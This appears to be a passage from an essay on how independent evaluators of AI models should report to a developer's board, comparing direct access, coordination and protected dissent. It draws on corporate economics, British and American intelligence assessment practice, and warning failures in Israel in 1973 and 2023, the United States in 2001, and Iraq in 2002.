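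Headquarters makes better decisions only if the managers are strongly biased and matching is important. If matching matters little, the managers do better however biased they are. They also do better, however much matching matters, if they value their own profits no more than about one and a half times as much as each other's. Even when headquarters does better, the gain can be small. With the three-to-one bias and δ = 1, its expected loss is only about 1.5% lower. If one manager chooses first, he can suit his own customers and leave the other to adjust. Headquarters therefore does better at any level of bias once matching is important enough.

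Alonso and colleagues knew of no statistical tests of these predictions, but they gave examples. In 1923 Alfred Sloan of General Motors set up a committee where engineers from different divisions could exchange ideas, while each division's manager kept full control of his own operation. The company also introduced a bonus that took account of the whole company's profits, instead of rewarding managers only for their own division's. Sloan thought the bonus had done almost as much as the system of coordination to make decentralisation work.

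### From divisions to assessors

Kellogg Insight's *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008), a business school's summary of the research, opens with two quotations from the debate over a national intelligence director, but the research is about who should make two decisions. A board considering a release makes only one decision, and the evaluators don't make any, whether they report to the board directly or through a coordinator. The success of local managers in the model is therefore not evidence for giving evaluators direct access to the board.

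The part about communication applies better. In the model, managers tell headquarters more than they tell each other, because headquarters' interests are closer to their own than another manager's are. Alonso and colleagues conclude that headquarters can be better placed to combine scattered information. An evaluator might similarly share an unfinished result with a neutral coordinator but not with a competing evaluator. This depends on the coordinator having no stake of their own. A head of safety whose bonus depends on the release date is more like another division manager than like headquarters.

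A fully neutral coordinator may be impossible to find. McKee (2008), in *The Organizational Design of Intelligence Failures*, argues that nobody can build a truly neutral hierarchy of analysts or separate the evaluation of data from the decision that will rest on it, so analysis inevitably follows the concerns of the people at the top. If he is right, a coordinator will tend to lean towards whatever the board already wants. The same applies to evaluators if the board chooses and pays them. His argument is therefore a reason for a board not to rely on any one person's account, including a coordinator's.

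The warning about exaggeration also applies here. Suppose a biology evaluator and a cybersecurity evaluator each want the company to fix their own finding, and both know that the head of safety likes to split the engineers' time between them. Each has a reason to overstate the danger, just as the American manager overstates the size of the car. Unlike the headquarters in the model, the coordinator can limit this by asking for evidence that he can check, as a board can with a biased manager.

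Evaluators do make some decisions of their own, such as which tests to run and how to score them, and the model fits these decisions well. They want methods that suit their own field, but the board can compare their results only if the methods match to some extent. Evaluators who care about the overall picture nearly as much as about their own part could agree on a common scale among themselves, as Sloan's engineers agreed on new devices. A coordinator with authority over methods is more useful when each evaluator mainly wants to promote her own test.

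## The case for a joint assessment with a protected right to dissent

The directors in the opening example could have both the head of safety's report and the evaluator's own account. The head of safety could collect the findings, show each evaluator the others' evidence and write one report for the board. The evaluator who discovered the split requests would read his draft first. If it concluded that the monitoring system catches such attacks, and the data convinced her, she would sign it. If she thought the system would miss half of them, she could attach a page of her own, which he could answer but not cut or reword.

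The board would then get one text on everything the assessors agree about, and separate notes only where they disagree. The notes should be better informed than a report sent directly by one evaluator. A dissenting evaluator has seen the monitoring data by the time she objects, so she is less likely to take up half an hour of the directors' time with a fault that somebody has already dealt with. The directors can read her objection next to the view it contradicts and ask both people why they disagree.

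The assessors remain separate throughout. Each chooses her own tests and reaches her own verdict, and the coordinator has authority over the joint text but not over the dissents.

### Multiple advocacy

The political scientist Alexander George, in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), worked out a version of this arrangement for American presidents. A president whose advisers disagree can use central management to discourage or neutralise the disagreement, but then he hears too little dissent. He can also leave the departments to bargain with each other, but a department's bargaining power may have little to do with how much it knows. George proposed a "mixed system" called multiple advocacy, in which people from different parts of the government, or from outside it if necessary, argue for different options in a structured debate and the president decides.

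The president has to make sure that somebody argues for each option worth considering, make up for differences in the advocates' resources, and correct problems in the process before they affect his choice. George counted access to the president as one of these resources, along with the president's trust and the ability to find allies in Congress or the press. Direct access should therefore be shared fairly within a coordinated system. A head of safety who meets the chief executive every week has an advantage over an outside evaluator who has never met her, even if the rules allow both to submit a page.

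Somebody has to run the debate on the president's behalf. Moens studies this role, called the "custodian", in *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, a thesis on the Carter presidency. A custodian who also argues for one of the options can give its supporters more time or put their paper at the top of the pile, so the custodian should be neutral. A head of safety who leads his own testing team is therefore a poor choice. The secretary of the board safety committee might do it better, with technical help.

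George's notes include an example of an issue that stalled for lack of such a process. According to the political scientist I. M. Destler, only the US Army really wanted to keep biological weapons, and within the Army mainly the branch that specialised in them. Yet the question did not reach the president, because the secretaries of defense and state both preferred to avoid the political damage of proposing a change. Destler gave much of the credit for President Nixon's decision to renounce the weapons to a system of studies that the White House ordered from the departments. Nobody had hidden any information, but both secretaries had avoided the subject, and the White House's order removed their reason for doing so.

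Some organisations instead appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the prevailing view whether or not he believes the argument. George was sceptical, and cited an account of how officials had "domesticated" the devil's advocates on Vietnam. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, a review of three decades of research, is slightly more favourable, concluding that devil's advocates help somewhat against conformity but that the practice is hard to implement. An evaluator who has watched a model carry out an attack is in a stronger position than a devil's advocate, because she has evidence and will probably keep arguing after the meeting.

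George's evidence for multiple advocacy was thin, although researchers have since produced a substantial body of work on the method, according to *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*. George discussed an experiment by Joseph Bower with 58 simulated budget committees, each made up of three Harvard business students. Members shared the same goals in only some of the committees. Bower recognised that severe conflict could keep a group from agreeing. But his committees decided by majority or unanimous vote, and George pointed out that none had a leader who listened to the argument and then decided. He suggested that such a leader could get the benefit of conflict without the deadlock. George's suggestion is plausible and fits a board that listens to assessors, but Bower did not test it.

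*Rejoinder to "Comment" by I. M. Destler* (George, 1972) replied to Destler's critical comment that multiple advocacy had been useful in several cases, including the American debate over Indochina in 1954 and the Cuban missile crisis. George chose the cases himself, so they cannot show how often the method fails. He also conceded that a crisis strains the method just when a balanced hearing matters most, which is a problem for evaluators who have a week before a release.

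Unlike risk assessors, George's advocates argue about what to do, and everyone expects them to be partial. An assessor who starts to think of herself as an advocate may exaggerate the danger. George's answer for governments was a competent analytical staff who report directly to the executive and can restrain partisan analyses.

### Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee

The British government has produced joint assessments through its Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) since the Second World War. Its members include the heads of the three intelligence agencies, the Chief of Defence Intelligence and senior officials from policy departments such as the Foreign Office.

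According to the Iraq Inquiry, the official investigation of Britain's part in the Iraq war, analysts on loan to the Cabinet Office draft each assessment from all available sources, including secret reports, diplomatic reporting and the news media. A Current Intelligence Group of working-level experts from the departments and agencies then challenges the draft. The Joint Intelligence Committee reviews the result before it goes to ministers. Davies, in *Twilight of the Joint Intelligence Committee?*, adds that the head of the drafting team typically chairs the group that challenges the draft. This is efficient, but the person who decides whether an objection has been met is usually the one whose text it criticises.

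The JIC's chairman has direct access to the Prime Minister. Sir John Scarlett, who held the post before the Iraq war, told the Iraq Inquiry that the chairman has no status separate from the committee and represents its views. The right of access therefore exists to serve the joint view, and a chairman would misuse it by promoting his own opinion.

The JIC differs from multiple advocacy in that its members try to agree. Davies writes that the need for consensus both supported and constrained the committee. It could not give departments orders and had to negotiate, though everyone knew that the chairman had the Prime Minister's authority behind him. Davies thinks the committee worked well, certainly better than the "strife-prone and chronically deadlocked" American machinery, and he regrets the changes that weakened it from 2009. But in an earlier article, *A Critical Look at Britain's Spy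 Machinery* (2005), he also described groupthink as a long-recognised risk of the committee's collegial methods.

The treatment of one dissenter in 2002 showed that the system lacked a protected right to dissent. Brian Jones, an analyst in the Defence Intelligence Staff, read a draft of the government's planned public dossier on Iraq's weapons. He wrote to his line manager that he had seen no intelligence that "shows" Iraq had continued to produce chemical agents, although he thought it probably had. The deputy chief of defence intelligence overruled him. As Davies recounts, one reason was a new report that seemed to settle the matter, which Jones was not allowed to read because the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) was still trying out the source. SIS withdrew the report in 2003 after the chain of informants behind it was discredited.

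Jones had no protected route past his managers, and he could not rebut evidence he had not seen. According to a passage quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, the restriction also hurt SIS, which lost the help of experts who could have assessed its new source. An AI developer may also have good security reasons for withholding an internal test result from an outside evaluator. But if managers then use the result to dismiss the evaluator's objection, the board will hear a disagreement in which only one side has seen the evidence.

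Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reviewed these events in 2004. The UK Government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005) lists the changes that followed. The agencies agreed on a procedure for showing sensitive reports to more people when necessary. Defence Intelligence staff could now take professional concerns, including dissent, to a nominated officer. The government set up a standing team to review and challenge draft assessments. The committee began recording minority views, including those from its working groups, in its minutes. If members could not agree, the chairman would describe the dissenting views in a note on the face of the assessment.

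A note on the face of the document is hard for a minister to miss. However, the chairman writes it, and the rule applies only when the committee is divided. The rule would probably not have helped Jones, because his superiors disagreed with him and the committee would have had no dissent to report. His view might have reached the minutes, or he could have gone to the nominated officer. An evaluator on a developer's staff therefore needs a right to dissent that belongs to her personally, because her manager could give up a right that belonged to her team.

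### Footnotes in American estimates

The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* describes how American agencies write joint assessments called National Intelligence Estimates, each on a country or an issue. Officials first circulate terms of reference that set out the main issues and who will draft what. One or more analysts write a draft, and senior officials from all the agencies review it, which can take a long time. The agency heads then consider it with the Director of National Intelligence. The conclusions are the director's official position, but an agency that disagrees can have its own view printed in the text or in a footnote.

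Dissenting footnotes were already part of the system in 1950, when the director could not make the other agencies join him in a disputed judgement. A CIA account of the process refers to the right of any member of the intelligence community to dissent from all or part of an estimate. This right is stronger than the British rule in one respect, because dissenters state their own alternative instead of relying on the chairman to describe it.

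How well the law protects the right to dissent depends on one condition in its wording. The Congressional Research Service quotes the National Security Act as requiring alternative views "whenever the Council considers appropriate". The Council produces the estimates, so this condition lets it decide whether readers learn that others disagree with it. In a letter to Congress, the advocacy group The Steady State quotes the requirement without that condition. A developer that copies the American system should omit the condition.

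Even when dissent can be recorded in footnotes, a director may delay a report until everyone agrees. Common Dreams (2007) carried a report that an estimate on Iran had been ready a year earlier, but the director had delayed it because he wanted consensus on the key conclusions. The claim came from an unnamed former CIA officer citing an unnamed official, so it is weak evidence about that estimate. Still, if the head of safety can hold a report back until everyone signs, the release may happen before the board learns that anyone objected. A deadline removes this power because the report goes to the board on the agreed date with whatever disagreements remain.

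### Centralisation as the wrong remedy

A joint assessment requires assessors to coordinate, but it does not require anyone to be in charge of them. Camacho and Glicksman argue that the 9/11 Commission and Congress both mistakenly treated centralisation as a cure for poor coordination. The Commission had found that agencies such as the FBI and the CIA failed to share information, and in 2004 Congress responded by centralising parts of the intelligence community under a new Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

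Suppose an FBI office learns that a suspect is taking flying lessons, and the CIA knows that he has met terrorists abroad. A rule requiring the agencies to share such information would connect the two facts and leave each agency with its own budget, staff and judgement. A new director above both agencies would connect the two facts only if he also made the agencies share information, and he might use his authority for other things.

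The reform's designers seem to have thought mainly about authority. Philip Zelikow, who ran the Commission's staff, later wrote in a CIA journal that the basic issues were how much centralised managerial authority was required and where in the government to put it. Neither issue concerns what agencies must tell each other. This criticism applies less to some of the Commission's other proposals, such as letting agencies search each other's databases, which would have improved coordination without moving any authority.

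Camacho and Glicksman also fault both bodies for not clearly separating the work of generating information, disseminating it and analysing it. The right structure may be different for each. This distinction supports the mixed position quite well when applied to AI evaluators. Evaluators should generate their results separately, so that they do not all share one team's blind spot. They should disseminate the results widely among themselves, because a finding about network access may matter only to someone who has found a flaw in server software. They can then analyse the results together, as long as those who reach a different conclusion can report it. A central testing office would save money, but it would merge the work of generating results, where separation is most useful.

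Others drew the opposite lesson from the reform. A witness told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in 2010 that the structure was not working as Congress had intended, and wanted to strengthen the director's authority. The disappointing results can't settle whether there was too much centralisation or too little, because both sides would have predicted them. The National Interest suggests that the new post appealed to Congress partly because it was a visible, concrete response to the attacks, which explains its popularity but does not show that creating it was a mistake.

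Advocates of authority are right that a duty to share needs enforcement. Agencies that fear losing influence may ignore it, and even the collegial JIC had the Prime Minister's backing. But the power to make assessors share their evidence is much narrower than the power to set their budgets or approve their conclusions, and a board could give its coordinator only the first.

### Four evaluators and one board

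A hypothetical example shows how much a dissent channel might be worth. Suppose four evaluators independently test each of 1,000 new models, 50 of which are dangerous. Each evaluator has a 70% chance of flagging a dangerous model (40% strongly, 30% weakly) and a 10% chance of flagging a safe one (1% strongly, 9% weakly). A strong flag is much better evidence of danger than a weak one.

Under pure direct access, the board hears of every flag. It misses a dangerous model only if all four evaluators miss it, a probability of 0.3⁴ = 0.008, so it hears of 99% of dangerous models. But all four stay silent about a safe model only 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time, so the board also gets an alert for 34% of safe models. That makes about 50 correct alerts and 327 false ones. Because only 13% of alerts are correct, the directors may well stop paying attention to them.

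Now suppose a coordinator tells the board about a model only if at least two evaluators flag it. The board then also misses the dangerous models that exactly one evaluator flags. The chance of exactly one flag is 4 × 0.7 × 0.3³ = 0.076, so the board hears of 1 − 0.008 − 0.076 = 92% of dangerous models. For safe models, that chance is 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.292, so the board hears of 1 − 0.656 − 0.292 = 5%. The board gets about 46 correct alerts and 50 false ones, so 48% of its alerts are correct.

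Under the mixed rule, the board hears of a model if at least two evaluators flag it or if one flags it strongly. It misses a dangerous model if nobody flags it (probability 0.008) or if the only flag is weak (4 × 0.3 × 0.3³ = 0.032), so it hears of 1 − 0.008 − 0.032 = 96% of dangerous models. A safe model gets no flags with probability 0.656 and a single weak flag with probability 4 × 0.09 × 0.9³ = 0.262, so the board hears of 1 − 0.656 − 0.262 = 8% of safe models. About 48 alerts are correct and 77 are false, so 38% are correct.

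If the coordinator is honest, the mixed rule has only a modest advantage over the two-flag rule. It catches about two more dangerous models per 1,000 but raises 28 more false alarms. Moving from the mixed rule to pure direct access would catch between one and two more but raise about 250 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a dangerous release would be and how many false alarms the directors can take seriously.

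The mixed rule is much more valuable if the coordinator suppresses some alerts. Suppose he suppresses 30% of those that pass through him. Under the two-flag rule, every alert passes through him, so the board hears of 0.916 × 0.7 = 64% of dangerous models. Under the mixed rule, strong flags go directly to the board, so he can't suppress them. At least one evaluator strongly flags a dangerous model with probability 1 − 0.6⁴ = 0.870. The remaining 0.960 − 0.870 = 0.089 (the last digit reflects rounding) depends on him, and he passes on 0.7 of that, or 0.062. The board therefore hears of 0.870 + 0.062 = 93% of dangerous models.

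| Rule | Dangerous models the board hears of | Safe models the board hears of | Alerts that are right | Dangerous models heard of if the coordinator suppresses 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag, direct to the board | 99% | 34% | 13% | 99% |
| Two flags, through the coordinator | 92% | 5% | 48% | 64% |
| Two flags, or one strong flag sent directly | 96% | 8% | 38% | 93% |

These figures depend heavily on the evaluators being independent. Suppose instead that all four use the same questions and scoring method, so that they always reach the same verdict with the same strength, flagging 70% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If the coordinator is honest, the board hears of 70% of dangerous models under any of the rules, and 27% of alerts are right, because the other three flags only repeat the first. If the coordinator suppresses 30% of warnings, the two-flag rule catches 49% of dangerous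 models and the mixed rule 61%. The dissent channel still helps, but it cannot alert the board to the 30% of dangerous models that all four evaluators miss.

Real evaluators would fall somewhere in between. They might use the same public test questions, or the same AI model to grade the answers. Even with separate methods, they would tend to miss the same well-hidden faults. Shared evidence can also be hard to recognise. The British assessment of September 2002 relied on four influential reports about Iraq's weapons. According to Davies, Butler's review team thought that one of them largely duplicated another from the same source, and that officials had described a different report as "confirming" earlier intelligence when it only complemented that intelligence.

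The mixed position seems to create this problem, since it involves assessors sharing evidence. As with cascades, the remedy is for the coordinator to collect every verdict before circulating any evidence. An assessor can still change her mind afterwards, but the coordinator will have the original verdicts and can see how many rested on the same data.

### Vague texts and wasted dissents

People who must agree on a text can often do so by choosing words that each reads differently. If one evaluator puts the chance of serious misuse at 10% and another at 60%, both can sign a sentence saying that the model "may pose a risk". In a paper published by the British Academy, the historian Peter Hennessy quotes a member of the JIC calling it "the highest drafting committee in the land". *Derek Grossman*, a Federal News Network interview with the RAND analyst about the American review process, asks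 whether leaders get balanced insight "or just blather".

A right to dissent reduces the pressure for such wording, because the drafters do not need everybody's signature. Common definitions also help, such as the "Yardstick" promoted by the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which now supports the JIC. It ties words such as "likely" to ranges of probability. But a numerical scale can also hide a disagreement. If the two evaluators compromise on 35%, the board will get a precise figure that neither believes. It would learn more from both estimates and the reason they differ, which may be that one evaluator assumes attackers will have expert help.

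Joint texts can also become too firm. According to the UK Government, Butler saw a risk that worst-case estimates about Iraq had lost their caveats and become the "prevailing wisdom". Assessments now include a box describing the extent and depth of the intelligence behind them. In the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, Scarlett said the box let the committee state its key judgements while flagging the caveats on the same page.

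A dissent is useful only if decision makers read it. The American estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons included alternative views, but it was 90 pages long, according to a statement reproduced by ProCon. Many dissents also contain too little to persuade readers. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2005) says that a good dissenting footnote should give a different answer and the reason for it, but that many, for lack of space, only reject the main text. A board can deal with both problems by putting dissents on the first page, giving the dissenter room to explain what evidence would change her mind, and recording its own reply in the minutes. The reply matters most because directors who have to write one will find it hard to avoid reading the dissent.

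Evaluators might also dissent too often. In the four-evaluator example, suppose they label half of their weak flags as strong to get the board's attention. The board then receives alerts about 21% of safe models instead of 8%, and only 19% of its alerts are right. If they label every flag as strong, the mixed rule becomes direct access. A fixed limit on dissents would prevent this, but an evaluator might use up her allowance before she found the fault that mattered. It would be better to require evidence with each strong flag and to record how each evaluator's earlier ones turned out. The record is useful only for faults that are eventually discovered, and a false alarm that led to a fix can look much like a correct one.

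The little evidence available suggests that dissents are more likely to be too rare than too common. The Los Angeles Times article describes analysts who are willing to record a dissent in a footnote and superiors who back down, since few of them want to be seen disagreeing with an official estimate. Some superiors stay silent and hope that the State Department's intelligence bureau will object instead. That is one writer's impression, but evaluators who depend on a developer for their next contract would have at least as much reason to wait for someone else to object. The coordinator can make it harder to stay silent by asking each evaluator to state in writing, before the report goes to the board, whether she agrees with it and which parts she lacked the evidence to judge.

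## Whether coordination loses warnings: the record in intelligence

The record of intelligence services is a good test of these positions because, after a disaster, an inquiry can often read the messages and find out where each warning stopped. Some failures involved filtering or stovepiping. In others, two agencies each had half the evidence and never compared it. In still others, the warning arrived intact but the decision maker did not believe it, a problem that neither direct access nor a coordinator does much to solve.

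### A single national assessor: Israel in 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about 2 p.m. on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973. Israel relied on reservists, who needed time to mobilise, and Major-General Eli Zeira, the director of military intelligence, had promised to give enough notice for that. His warning came at about 4:30 that morning, and he expected the war to start at 6 p.m. The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry, concluded that he had no grounds for the promise. The army had trusted the promise so completely that it had no detailed plan for holding both fronts without the reserves.

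Zeira's staff knew that Egypt and Syria had massed forces on the borders on an unprecedented scale, and during the night of 4 October they learned that the families of Soviet advisers were leaving Syria. But they interpreted the evidence through a theory, which became known as "the conception", that Egypt would not attack until it had the air power to strike Israel's airfields and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. They therefore concluded that the Egyptian troops were on an exercise and the Syrian troops were there for defence. On the day before the attack, the research department still rated the probability of war as low. It had missed a change in Egypt's aims. President Anwar Sadat had settled on a limited war to force Israel to negotiate, and he could fight it without that air power.

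The warning stopped in the research department because nobody else in Israel was responsible for evaluating intelligence for the government, so the prime minister, the defence minister and the cabinet received only that department's assessment. Roll (2025) writes in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* that Zvi Zamir, the head of the foreign intelligence service Mossad, did give the government a correct warning, but that nobody heeded it. Mossad collected intelligence but had no unit to evaluate it, so Zamir was setting his sources against the judgement of the acknowledged experts.

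The monopoly also gave ministers an excuse. The Agranat Commission called for the removal of Zeira, his head of research and the army's chief of staff, but it cleared the defence minister of direct personal responsibility, reasoning that he had no duty to order precautions beyond those his generals had recommended. Clearing him would have been harder if a second agency had told him that war was likely.

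Shlaim (1976), in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, blames the monopoly for much of the dogmatic thinking and describes the Commission's remedies. Mossad and the Foreign Ministry would each do their own evaluation of intelligence. Military intelligence would concentrate on military questions, and its reports to other bodies would show where its own analysts disagreed. The prime minister would have an intelligence adviser with a small staff and access to every agency's material. The adviser would coordinate, but the Commission insisted that he must not block the agency heads' access to the prime minister, so its recommendation was close to the mixed position.

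Military intelligence also gained a review department whose job was to argue against the prevailing assessment. The Jerusalem Post describes it as a central outcome of the Commission's report. Israelis call it Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "on the contrary".

The United States misjudged the same war, and in its case a rule about which agencies could issue assessments did cause a warning to be lost. In September 1973 an intern at the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, concluded that war was imminent, and her colleagues gradually came to agree. But the agency could not issue "finished intelligence", meaning assessments as opposed to intercepted messages, so it could not send out this view as its own. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War*, she briefed CIA staff on 4 October, and they were sceptical. The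 CIA's postmortem blamed preconceptions, too much information and groupthink, according to the CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*. American analysts had also relied heavily on the Israeli assessment, so the two governments' agreement was little better evidence than a single opinion.

### Israel's reforms, fifty years later

Israel had adopted only part of the Commission's plan when Hamas attacked from Gaza on 7 October 2023. Roll blames the partial adoption on resistance from military intelligence and a lack of interest among politicians. Zamir later wrote that two senior ministers in the 1970s had not wanted the prime minister to gain so much authority over intelligence. Military intelligence remained the dominant assessor but was no longer the only one. According to INSS, an Israeli security institute, the prime minister and his security cabinet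 also heard regularly from the heads of Mossad and the domestic service Shin Bet. Shin Bet shared responsibility for assessing Gaza.

The additional assessors made the same mistake. Military intelligence, Shin Bet and the political leadership all believed that Hamas feared Israeli retaliation and wanted to keep the economic benefits of calm. Roll thinks this belief came to a considerable extent from the politicians, who had built a strategy on it. McKee predicts such failures. He argues that competition between agencies cannot correct an error that starts at the top, because the people there control budgets and promotions, so the agencies end up competing to support the same theory. This is too strong as a general rule, since American agencies openly disagreed with each other about Iraq in 2002, but it fits Israel in 2023 well.

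Many people in the lower ranks raised the alarm. Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, use press reports to trace where the warnings stopped. More than a year before the attack, military intelligence had obtained Hamas's invasion plan, which it called "Jericho Wall", but officers considered it aspirational. In July 2023 a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, reported that elite Hamas battalions were drilling twice a week, apparently to seize Israeli villages. "This is a plan designed to start a war," she wrote. A senior officer in the unit replied that the scenario was "completely imaginary", and her warning did not go up the chain of command. Soldiers watching the border reported that people with maps were studying the fence. Superiors told one soldier that these people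 were farmers, and a commander threatened another with a court-martial if she kept talking about "nonsense".

The officers thought they were sparing their superiors a false alarm, which is what middle managers are supposed to do. This was filtering, but probably not the kind that economists' models of biased managers describe, because the officers do not seem to have been hiding a danger they believed in.

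Information also failed to pass between branches. Ynetnews' *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan* reports that the head of the army's Operations Division, which directs its forces, never received a briefing on Jericho Wall. A direct line from Unit 8200 to the prime minister would not have fixed this, because the general who needed the plan was in another branch.

A tip to Shin Bet shows how several weak warnings can fail one at a time. Officers there did not pass the tip on because they expected more intelligence to confirm it if an attack were near. But other people were setting aside the confirming reports for the same reason. On the evening and night before the Hamas attack alone, military intelligence and the army's Southern Command received at least five warning signs, according to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*, and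 officers explained them away.

Suppose the chance of an attack on a given night is 1%, and each sign is three times as likely if an attack is coming as if it is not. One sign raises the chance to only 3%, which hardly justifies alerting a general. Five independent signs raise it to 71%. But the signs may not have been independent. One was that dozens of Hamas members had switched on Israeli SIM cards, which they had also done during earlier exercises. If an exercise would have produced all five signs, together they were not much better evidence of an attack than one. Someone had to compare the signs to judge whether they were independent, which is a coordinator's job.

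The chief of staff discussed the signs during the night with the commander of the southern front and the head of operations. Ynetnews' *New revelations on Oct. 7 failures show incorrect assessments* reports that neither the head of military intelligence nor the head of its research division, an expert on Gaza, took part. The chief of staff thus heard directly from the field commander but not from the assessors. Hanauer and Connell report that the officers assumed Hamas was holding an exercise and left the border forces as they were, and quote a battalion commander who said that with one hour's warning "everything would have looked different".

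### The reviewer who could write to everyone

The review department of military intelligence is the best test of direct access in the Israeli record. By 2023 it consisted of one civilian employee of the army and a few reservists, but its head could still address senior decision makers directly. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports that he wrote twice in late September to all the senior decision makers in the army and the government, arguing that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. Hanauer and Connell add that he gave a speech at a meeting of the intelligence branch and, ten days before the attack, a presentation to the head of military intelligence. Nobody stopped or softened these warnings, but they had no effect.

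There are several possible explanations. Senior people receive a great deal of paper, and some may not have read his letters. Disagreeing was his job, so readers could treat the letters as routine. His argument, as the press reports it, rested mainly on changes in Hamas's strategic position, while sentries and the officer in Unit 8200 had the most vivid evidence. He had a route to the decision makers, and a letter from him that added her details of the drills to his argument would have been harder to dismiss. Hanauer and Connell doubt, however, that any amount of staff would have persuaded leaders so attached to their assumptions.

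Shlaim's article quotes a proposal by the psychologist Joseph de Rivera that might have helped. He wanted organisations to assign a permanent group to argue the opposing case, with access to the leadership and regular chances to speak. Leaders would give the group feedback showing that they had understood its argument, and the group could require them to state the assumptions behind their policy. Israel's reviewer had access, but the published accounts give no sign that anyone had to answer him. An evaluator who can write to a board but gets no reply is in much the same position.

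Two other warnings show that a route to the top can be limited or slow. Egypt's intelligence chief reportedly telephoned Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu in late September to warn of "a terrible operation". An American congressman confirmed that a warning had come from Cairo, but Netanyahu's office denied receiving one. The head of the research division had drafted an emergency letter to the prime minister, warning that Israel's enemies thought the time was right to attack. He had asked his superiors for permission to send it and they had agreed, but he was waiting for a holiday to end when Hamas attacked.

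### Evidence in separate agencies: the United States in 2001

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies needed someone to put their evidence together more than they needed someone to take it to senior officials. The 9/11 Commission found that in January 2000 the CIA learned that a suspected al-Qaeda member, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had an American visa. Two months later it learned that his companion, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. It did not ask for their names to go on a watchlist until late August 2001. Both men were on the aircraft that hit the Pentagon. In July 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix had suggested that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. In August, the FBI's Minneapolis office arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, whose behaviour at a flight school had alarmed his instructors.

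Direct access would have helped very little, because none of these reports was alarming enough alone. One of them did reach George Tenet, the director of the CIA, in a briefing about Moussaoui titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but he saw no connection to al-Qaeda. He would have needed the agent's memo from Phoenix to see one, and that memo was at another agency.

An essay on the international relations website E-IR argues that the intelligence services delivered the warning and two administrations responded too slowly, so poor communication did not cause the failure. Presidents Clinton and Bush and their advisers knew that bin Laden was a serious threat. The president's daily intelligence briefing of 6 August 2001 covered bin Laden's wish to strike inside the United States, and earlier briefings had mentioned hijackings. Yet Bush's cabinet did not meet to consider a draft policy on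 al-Qaeda until 4 September.

The essay is right about the general threat, but a president who knows that al-Qaeda wants to hijack aircraft still does not know which passengers to stop. Better policy might have meant locked cockpit doors and stricter searches, while combining the evidence might have led the FBI to particular hijackers. So senior officials failed to believe the warnings, and people lower down failed to compare their evidence. The Commission's proposal for a national intelligence director concentrated on the second failure.

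### Iraq in 2002: recorded dissents

The American dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes is close to a test of the mixed position. In 2001 the CIA learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength tubes, and its analysts concluded they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, thought they were for artillery rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. The October 2002 estimate included both dissents. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that the tubes had been for rockets.

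The journalist Murray Waas reported in 2006 that President Bush had received a one-page summary of the estimate that mentioned the disagreement. If so, the dissent reached him about as well as any procedure could have ensured. In January 2003 Bush nonetheless told Congress that Iraq had tried to buy tubes suitable for making nuclear weapons, without mentioning that his own experts disagreed about them. The Energy Department had also weakened its dissent by accepting, on other grounds, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, so a busy reader could conclude that the dispute over the tubes made no difference.

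Bush's daily briefings, his most direct source of intelligence, seem to have been worse than the long estimate. The WMD Commission, which he appointed to investigate the errors about Iraq, found that the briefings were more alarmist and gave fewer qualifications. Their headlines and repetition also made a few sources look like many. Analysts who write every day for one powerful reader have to be brief and want to be interesting, so caveats can be lost even when their reports reach that reader directly.

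The Commission recommended coordinators with limited powers. In *Analysis*, a chapter of its 2005 report, it found that analysts in the 15 intelligence organisations were often unaware of similar work elsewhere. Some organisations had contributed to a database of analysts' skills only on condition that the others could not see their entries. But the Commission thought that separate groups of analysts served a "vital function" by encouraging competing views. It wanted the coordinators, called "Mission Managers" and each responsible for one subject, to find gaps, call on experts from any agency and present everyone's views to decision makers.

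These managers would not do much analysis themselves. A manager who disagreed with the prevailing view could add his own view as an alternative but could not suppress anyone else's. The Commission admitted that a manager with strong opinions might still discourage competition.

### Iraq in 2002: claims that went round the experts

While the agencies argued about tubes, a policy office in the Pentagon was bypassing them on Iraq's links to al-Qaeda. Staff of Douglas Feith, the under secretary of defense for policy, reread the agencies' reports and concluded that Iraq and al-Qaeda had a mature relationship. They briefed the defense secretary and then Tenet in August 2002, and the deputy national security adviser and the vice president's chief of staff in September. The White House version included a slide criticising how the agencies assessed such information. Feith's staff had left that slide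 out when they briefed Tenet, who ran the agencies.

In 2007 the Defense Department's Inspector General found this work lawful and authorised but inappropriate, because the briefing was in effect an intelligence assessment and did not clearly show where it departed from the agencies' consensus. Feith replied that his staff had been criticising that consensus, as policy officials should. His argument has some merit, since every inquiry into Iraq wanted more challenge to accepted views. But White House officials heard the criticism without a reply from the agencies. If the slide had also been in Tenet's briefing, he could have responded before the White House heard it.

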